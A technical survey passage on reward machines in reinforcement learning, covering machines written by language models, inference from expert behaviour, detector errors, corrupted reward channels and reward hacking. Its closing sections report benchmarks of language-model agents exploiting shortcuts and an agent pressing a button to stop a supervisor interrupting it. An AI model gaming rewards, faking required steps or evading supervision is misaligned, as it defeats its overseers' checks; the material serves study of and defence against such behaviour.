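2. A second model criticises the machine, looking for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit. The first model revises it over several rounds, and a person can take over the critic's role.
3. The model writes a short Python function for each event, which returns true or false. These functions form the labelling function, and they go through a critic too.
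4. The model describes each machine state in words, such as "pick up a blue key". Another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

The agent then learns from the environment's own reward plus the machine's rewards, and its policy receives the embedding of the current machine state as an extra input. For DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, the model wrote this machine:

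| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | has the key | $u_1$ | 0.2 |
| $u_1$ | door is open | $u_2$ | 0.3 |
| $u_1$ | no longer has the key | $u_0$ | −0.2 |
| $u_2$ | at the goal | $u_3$ | 1 |

Each experiment had three runs. In DoorKey, the agent with the reward machine earned more reward than a plain deep Q-network, a deep Q-network with a curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose actions directly. In three harder grid tasks, it came close to the maximum reward, while the others made no progress. In Craftium, a 3D world resembling Minecraft, it consistently learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. Without the machine, the agent made very little progress there. The machine also raised success rates on most of the five robot-arm tasks tested from the Meta-World benchmark.

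These comparisons show that generated intermediate rewards are much better than a single reward at the end. None of them included a handwritten machine, so they don't show how a generated machine compares with an expert's.

The embeddings let the agent reuse what it has learned. After training on two tasks, an agent was given a new machine and solved a third task, which combined familiar steps in a new way, without further training. This test covered one combination in the same kind of grid world. In a separate test, an agent trained on up to ten tasks at once needed both the machine's rewards and the embeddings to keep performing well.

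### How often the generated machines were wrong

Creus Castanver and colleagues report that three of seven groups of tasks needed a human correction. In one grid task, the machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, its rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding progress through doors. In Meta-World, the robot learned to grasp the object and then not move it, so a person changed the size of the rewards.

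Open models also wrote reward machines for 1,000 grid tasks, with no human corrections. Larger models such as Qwen3-32B were judged correct much more often than small ones. But the judge was another language model, Qwen3-30B, from the same family as one of the best-performing models, so it may miss the same kinds of errors that model makes.

The paper prints its machines and detectors, and some of the listings contain faults that a reader can find by hand:

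- In the Meta-World machine, approaching the object earns 0.2, grasping it earns 0.4 and dropping it costs 0.4. A robot that repeats this loop gains 0.2 each time. Ignoring discounting, twelve loops earn 2.4, which is more than the 2.3 that the machine pays for carrying a grasped object to its goal and finishing.
- In the Craftium machine, the rewards for stone, iron and diamond belong to transitions that don't exist. Taken literally, only wood earns anything, so the agent probably trained on a different version.
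- In a task with two locked doors, the detector for "entered the goal room" returns true whenever the agent is in the leftmost five columns, wherever the room actually is. Entering the room earns 0.3 and ends the machine. If the ball is in that room, the agent can never collect the machine's reward of 1 for picking it up.

The first fault also matters for the paper's theory. Its theorem on preserving the best policy requires that no loop has a positive total reward. The paper states that all its machines meet this condition, but the printed Meta-World machine doesn't, even though a person had adjusted its rewards.

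The agents may have succeeded despite such faults because they also received the environment's own reward for finishing the task. An agent that learned from the machine alone would not have this reward to correct for the faults.

### Newer generated machines

ARM-FM's detectors read the simulator's internal state, such as the variable that records what the agent is carrying. A robot with only a camera has no such variable, so RM-VLM, by Parac and Ardon and their coauthors, detects events with its vision-language model instead. A language model writes the machines. It first lists the events that a set of tasks needs, then splits each task into subtasks, writes a small machine for each and combines them. The prompt also describes physical constraints, such as the one on the locked drawer, so the machine can include them. The robot-arm success rates in the previous section came from machines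 that experts wrote, so they don't measure how well the language model writes them.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of the kind in ARM-FM's listings, but matching the intended meaning still seems difficult. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) used formal specifications written by language models to decide whether 557 programs met their requirements. The specifications rejected many correct programs, and syntax errors explained only part of this. The models also had trouble distinguishing specifications that matched the requirement from ones that only matched a faulty program. ARM-FM's critic faces a similar problem with reward machines, since it must detect when a plausible machine differs from what the user asked for.

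### Inferring a machine from behaviour

If an expert can already do the task, a reward machine can be inferred from the expert's behaviour, without anyone having to describe the task. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the machine's transitions and the labelling function without observing rewards, labels or machine states. The method assumes that the expert is optimal for a known type of objective, the usual return plus a bonus for acting randomly. It also assumes access to $\pi_h(a \mid s, \tau)$, the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ after passing through the states $\tau$.

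The method relies on the observation that if the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the row of four fields (market, start, equipment, platinum), the expert crosses the equipment field in both directions, so the machine must be in different states on the two visits. A SAT solver looks for transitions and labels under which the two histories in every such pair lead to different states.

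Histories of a limited length are enough. With $|S|$ environment states and at most $u_{\max}$ machine states, the sufficient length is

$$l^* = |S|\,u_{\max}^2$$

For a 4 by 4 grid and four machine states, this is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. In the proof, the true and inferred machines run side by side. There are only 256 combinations of field, true state and inferred state, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Removing the steps between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history with the same ending.

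### Why behaviour doesn't identify the machine

One possible reward machine for the row of four fields gives a reward of 1.1 if the agent fetches equipment, digs up platinum and reaches the market. Another gives 1.1 if the agent digs up platinum and then reaches the market, whether or not it has fetched equipment.

| Walk | Machine that requires equipment | Machine that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
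| start, equipment, platinum, equipment, start, market | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| start, side path, platinum, side path, start, market | 0 | 1.1 |

The row has no side path, so every agent that reaches the platinum has already crossed the equipment field. An optimal expert therefore behaves identically under both machines after every history. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay call such machines policy-equivalent and look for the smallest one, which here is the machine that ignores equipment. That machine works in this mine, but in a mine with a side path, the agent might reach the platinum without equipment.

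Even if the transitions are right, the rewards are ambiguous too. Potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy, so watching the expert can't reveal whether its rewards include a shaping bonus. The paper infers only the transitions and labels, and leaves the rewards to earlier methods.

A different kind of ambiguity comes from too little data, and active queries can remove it. The algorithm takes a sample of the machines that still fit the data and looks for two histories that about half of them send to the same machine state and half to different ones. It then checks how the expert acts after each history. If the actions differ, every machine that merged the two histories is wrong. If the actions match, the query rules out no machines, because different machine states can call for the same action. In the row of fields, for example, the expert moves right from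 the starting position both before and after fetching equipment.

Shehab and his coauthors tested this on a robot that patrols four areas of a 4 by 4 grid in a fixed order. Histories of up to six steps left 1,152 candidates. All histories of up to nine steps identified the machine, but they produced about 414 million pairs that the solver might have to keep apart, taking up almost 25 GB. The active method made at most 250 queries for each extra step of length. By length 13, it had found the right machine, apart from the names of its states and labels, in 96.6% of 30 trials, and it stored only 292,000 pairs. Randomly chosen queries still left 378 candidates on average.

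Even unlimited queries would not distinguish the two platinum machines, because the queries cover only histories that are possible in the expert's environment. With finite data from a real expert, the observed action frequencies will differ slightly after almost any two histories, so the learner needs a statistical test to decide which differences are significant. If the expert takes a detour out of habit, the learner could also add a machine state that has nothing to do with the task.

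### Checking a machine before training

The three sources produce different faults, so they call for different checks:

| Source | Likely fault | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A person | a missing "always", or a bad walk that nobody thought of | judge walks on which two candidate machines differ |
| A language model | a missing event, a profitable loop, a detector that fits only one map | search for loops, test the detectors, do short training runs |
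| Observed behaviour | a condition that the expert's environment never put to the test | watch the expert in a second environment |

A program can search for profitable loops without running the environment, by treating the machine as a graph and looking for a cycle whose rewards add up to more than zero. This would have caught the fault in the Meta-World machine, and a penalty of 0.6 for dropping the object would have fixed it. Some tasks, such as running back and forth for as many laps as possible, are supposed to contain profitable loops, so a person still has to decide whether a loop is a mistake.

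Comparing two machines is just as mechanical. Suppose a designer and a language model each write a machine for Mining, and in the model's version an agent that is carrying platinum swaps it for gold when it walks over some. The program starts both machines together, tries every label, and keeps track of the pairs of states they reach:

| Label | Designer's machine | Model's machine |
|---|---|---|
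| {E} | equipment, reward 0 | equipment, reward 0 |
| {P} | platinum, reward 0 | platinum, reward 0 |
| {G} | platinum, reward 0 | gold, reward 0 |
| {M} | episode over, reward 1.1 | episode over, reward 1 |

Two five-state machines have at most 25 pairs of states, so with 32 labels the search needs at most 800 steps. The search returns the shortest walk on which the machines' rewards differ, and the designer only has to decide how to reward that walk. For stochastic reward machines, the search can compare mean rewards instead.

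Neither check tests the labelling function. Both would accept the detector that mistakes the leftmost five columns for the goal room, because they assume the label "entered the goal room" is correct. To find that fault, someone has to put the agent in known places on several maps and compare the detector's output with what is there. A short training run can reveal other problems, such as the robot that grasped the object and stopped, but only if someone watches the agent's behaviour as well as its reward.

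A machine can also be impossible to complete in a particular environment. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, generated random reward machines and random grid worlds, and most combinations had no solution. Using only objects that exist in the grid helps, but a key may still lie behind the door it opens. They point out that guaranteeing a solution may require solving the task first. So if an agent earns nothing in a trial run, the designer can't immediately tell whether the machine is impossible to complete or the agent needs more training.

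## When the machine rewards the wrong behaviour

A reward machine can have correct states and transitions and still reward the wrong behaviour, because its only input is the labels. A random labelling error, such as a sensor's occasional false alarm, does limited harm, but a systematic error, which recurs whenever the agent is in the same situation, can do much more because the agent can learn to seek out that situation.

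### Random and systematic errors

Suppose nobody at the Mining market inspects the ore. The agent's reward is whatever the reward machine outputs, based on labels from a detector. The agent has just picked up equipment. Real platinum is four moves away, and the market is four moves beyond it. A patch of bare rock is one move away, and the market is three moves beyond that.

Now compare two detectors. One reports platinum by mistake on a random 1% of steps. The other is right everywhere except on the bare rock, where it always reports platinum. On a grid of 100 fields, both are wrong about 1% of the time for an agent that wanders at random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of the two routes are:

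| Route | Value with random errors | Value with the fixed error | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum, then the market (8 moves) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bare rock, then the market (4 moves) | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0 |

With random errors, the agent may earn 1.1 on its first walk over the rock, but a false alarm occurs on only 3% of such walks, so the average soon falls. It stays above 0 because false alarms only add reward, but even waiting beside the market for one is worth only about 0.09. With the fixed error, every walk over the rock earns 1.1, so more data only strengthens the agent's estimate that this is the better route.

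An observed reward is the true reward plus a bias plus noise with mean zero. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias. Corazza and colleagues prove that SRMI recovers the mean of the observed rewards, which includes any bias. A faulty meter that adds 0.1 to every sale does little harm, since gold and platinum keep their order. The bias from the bare rock is worse because it depends on what the agent does. SRMI would find no counterexample here either, because the payments after a visit to the rock lie between 0.9 and 1.3, as they should after the label {P}.

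QRM would quickly learn to use the rock. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and the table for $v_2$ (equipment and platinum) is already correct. Each step from the equipment field onto the rock moves its entry in the $v_1$ table halfway towards 0.80. The entry is 0.40 after one step and 0.60 after two, which is already higher than the value of the honest route. Because QRM updates every table after every step, these steps change the $v_1$ entry even if the agent is carrying real platinum at the time.

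The machine can still reward the wrong behaviour when the agent keeps a belief over machine states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* defines the reward under uncertain labels as the average of the machine's rewards, weighted by the probability of each transition. In the coffee task, an agent with a belief of 0.65 in "has coffee" therefore receives a reward of 0.65 on reaching the office. If the sensor always falsely detects coffee on one field, three readings there raise the belief to 0.96, and the agent receives 0.96 for reaching the office without coffee.

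A related failure occurred in Li and colleagues' gold-mining grid experiment, where one square held only fool's gold but the detector gave it a 60% chance of being gold. One agent treated the detector's most likely output as true, so it usually dug there and went straight to the depot, which earned it no reward. Training used the true rewards, so the error was in the agent's record of its own progress. If the rewards had come from the same detector, the agent would have been rewarded for this trip.

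### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, worked out when an agent can learn in spite of such errors. They add two things to an ordinary decision process: a true reward function $\dot R$ and a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward of each state into the one the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

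All rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. $C_s$ therefore maps every true reward to 1 in the shower but leaves it unchanged in the kitchen. The agent sees only $\hat R$, but its regret is measured by the true reward it misses.

Their impossibility theorem says that if $\dot R$ and $C$ could be any functions at all, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which the true reward of every state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function undoes the change:

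$$C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

Both worlds show the agent the same rewards, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose it runs for $t$ steps and collects a true reward of $G$ in the first world. It then collects $t - G$ in the mirror world. If the best policy in the first world collects $M$ and the worst collects $m$, the best in the mirror world collects $t - m$. The two regrets are

$$M - G \qquad\text{and}\qquad (t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$$

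The agent's losses in the two worlds add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. If the best policy earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10, every agent loses at least 40 in one of the two worlds. The robot could treat the shower reward as false, but it has just as much reason to treat the reward for baking cakes as false.

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough to fix this. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments with at most two corrupt states, many rewarding states and complete freedom of movement. An agent that maximises the observed reward can still lose almost all the available reward there. With 25 states that might be corrupt, its worst-case regret is 0.96 per step. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can also lose almost all of it. It can't tell which states are corrupt, so it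 settles on the state that looks best, which may be corrupt.

The root of the trouble is that the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If the shower's reward is false, no other state can contradict it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that can learn about one state while they are in another, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If at most $q$ states corrupt the information the agent receives there, it can learn the true reward of a state in finite expected time under either of two conditions:

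- it can observe that reward from some state known to be safe, such as the laboratory
- it can observe that reward from more than $2q$ states, so that a majority of the reports must be right

With two corrupt states, five reports are enough. But the theorem assumes that an error depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. That assumption holds for the shower but not for the bare rock. If the detector mistakes the rock for platinum because of how it looks, photographs from five different fields will all give the wrong answer. The agent then needs a different kind of check, such as a buyer who weighs the ore.

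The model from Everitt and colleagues also doesn't match reward machines because it assumes that the agent always knows its state. They leave open what happens when that information is corrupt as well. A false platinum label corrupts it by moving the machine into $v_2$ while the agent is carrying nothing.

If no further information is available, the agent can still limit its losses by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of going to the best one. If there are many good states and few corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. When the agent can stay in any state it likes and rewarding states are plentiful, its regret per step is at most

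$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

which is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tested Q-learning and quantilising agents on a grid of 25 tiles, including one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. Over 100 runs, Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, it observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true reward of 0.009, while the best quantilising agent earned about 0.77. With a single good tile, the best quantilising agent earned only 0.38, and results varied widely between runs.

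### Why noisy prices are a different problem

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to SRMI, because SRMI's setting excludes the mirror worlds. Corazza and colleagues define the true reward as the mean of what the agent observes, so a delivery with an average observed reward of 1.1 can't have a true reward of zero. Of the other assumptions, the noise bound $\epsilon_c$ lets the agent recognise a reward that is inconsistent with its machine, and Assumption 1 lets it separate situations with different mean rewards.

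A small bias would also be tolerable. If the mean observed reward is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ per step, because the policy that looks best can be overrated by at most $\varepsilon$ per step and the truly best policy underrated by at most the same amount. Everitt and colleagues considered this assumption and rejected it because all their examples violate it. The bare rock violates it too, since the average observed reward is 1.1 for ore worth nothing.

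$\varepsilon$ and $\epsilon_c$ are easy to confuse. A sensor's stated tolerance may justify $\epsilon_c = 0.2$ for the spread of individual readings, but it doesn't cover cases where the sensor measures the wrong thing. Corazza and colleagues cite the impossibility result and note that methods for richer kinds of noise don't carry over readily to non-Markovian rewards.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as optimisation that raises a proxy reward, the one used in training, while worsening performance on the true objective.

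*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) made the idea precise. As *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) restates the definition, a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \;\Longrightarrow\; J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \ge J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

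The Mining machine with the faulty detector fails this test because switching from the honest route to the bare rock raises the proxy return from 0.53 to 0.80 and lowers the true return from 0.53 to 0.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Visiting the bare rock is gaming, while overwriting the variable that stores the machine state would be tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar line between flawed rewards and environments with too few constraints, but calls that line fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

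Recent measurements of reward hacking come mostly from language models working as agents on programming and data tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude 4.5 models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates are lower bounds because the automatic classifier can miss new kinds of exploit.

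All 13 models exploited the same shortcuts more often on harder versions of the tasks. The two models that had a rate of zero on the original tasks rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be chance. Training may also matter. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

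Newer agents do not clearly behave better than older ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five benchmarks generally became more common with each model release until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges classified 57.1% of final submissions as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, at 76.1%.

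Much of the variation between these figures comes from the tasks. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking by any agent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its automatic check flagged most runs on another benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against pooling such rates. It recommends that a report state what opportunity the agent had to hack, how the evaluators decided a run was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

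Closing loopholes seems to work better than asking agents not to use them. An instruction to produce valid results lowered the exploit rate on BAITBENCH by only 6.2 percentage points. When Thaman tightened the output checks, verified individual steps, randomised intermediate outputs and restricted access to files, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still solved about 83% of the tasks. The result covers only the exploits that current models find, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models improve.

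### Does structure close loopholes or add them?

None of these benchmarks used reward machines, but Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that also applies to them. Any evaluator gives the same score to many different behaviours, and an agent under pressure to score well tends towards the easiest of them. They point out that even rewards based on a definite check, such as a correct final answer, usually ignore how the agent got there. A reward machine's rewards do depend on how the agent got there, but only through the labels. Real platinum and the bare rock produce the same label, so they earn the same reward.

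The first argument for structure is that it requires an agent to complete steps in order. An agent in Mining can't earn anything by skipping the equipment. In the bare-rock example, the faulty detector let the agent skip one stage, but it still had to fetch the equipment. This could matter in practice, since skipping or faking required steps was the most common type of exploit in Thaman's benchmark, at 31%. However, the two changes that helped most on their own were stricter evaluation boundaries and restricted file access, not step verification. For reward machines, the benefit of required order is so far only an argument. Toro Icarte, Corazza and their colleagues measured how much reward agents earned when the labels were assumed to be correct, so the agents had no detector errors to exploit.

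The closest experiment used logical formulas. In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where pressing a button stops a supervisor from interrupting them. The agent pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs with the ordinary task reward, and in none of 50 with rewards based on the formula "reach the goal and never press the button". But whoever wrote that formula knew about the button. The result shows that a structured reward can rule out a shortcut somebody has thought of, and a plain penalty for pressing the button might have done the same.

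Inspection is the other argument in favour. A formula has separate clauses, so an auditor can ask which of them affected the agent's behaviour. Bacchiani did this in a grid where the agent had to reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a reset square if it had ever stepped on an activation square:

$$\mathsf{F}\,\textit{goal} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{hole} \;\wedge\; \mathsf{G}(\textit{act} \to \mathsf{F}\,\textit{reset})$$

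An agent can satisfy the last clause by resetting or by never activating anything. To tell the two apart, Bacchiani's test makes the reset impossible and checks whether the successful episode would still satisfy the formula. If it would, the agent satisfied the clause by never activating anything. Agents with the same success rate and the same task reward differed on this test. In a taxi task, every trained agent avoided the situation that called for a maintenance visit, so their perfect records are no evidence that they would make the visit when it was due.

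An opaque reward has no clauses to audit in this way. But someone has to run the audit, and people who only read specifications often miss their faults. Bacchiani's study included 24 published reward machine tasks, but used them only to check whether weakening a clause and retraining would be a valid test of the clause's influence, without training any agents on them. The evidence that inspection helps with reward machines is anecdotal. For example, people corrected some of the machines in the ARM-FM experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues.

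The main argument against structure is that each event needs a detector, which an agent can exploit. If each of Mining's five detectors had a 10% chance of a blind spot like the bare rock, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$. Opaque reward code would need the same detectors if it depended on the same events, so the extra risk comes from rewarding or requiring intermediate steps, not from writing them down as a machine. Li and colleagues' experiments partly test this argument on reward machines. In their gold-mining, driving and cleaning tasks, detection errors led some agents to a wrong machine state and then to the wrong behaviour. However, the detectors did not compute the training reward in these experiments, so agents could not increase that reward by exploiting them.

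A precise specification of the wrong aim is still wrong. QRM's convergence proof holds for any machine, including one that rewards the wrong behaviour. In practice, the ARM-FM robot learned to grasp its object and then not move it. Formal checking doesn't prevent this problem either. *SpecRL* (2026) trains language models to write formal specifications for programs and rewards specifications that a verifier can prove. A trivial specification, such as one that requires only "true", always passes, so it can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. The designers had to set the reward for trivial specifications to zero by hand.
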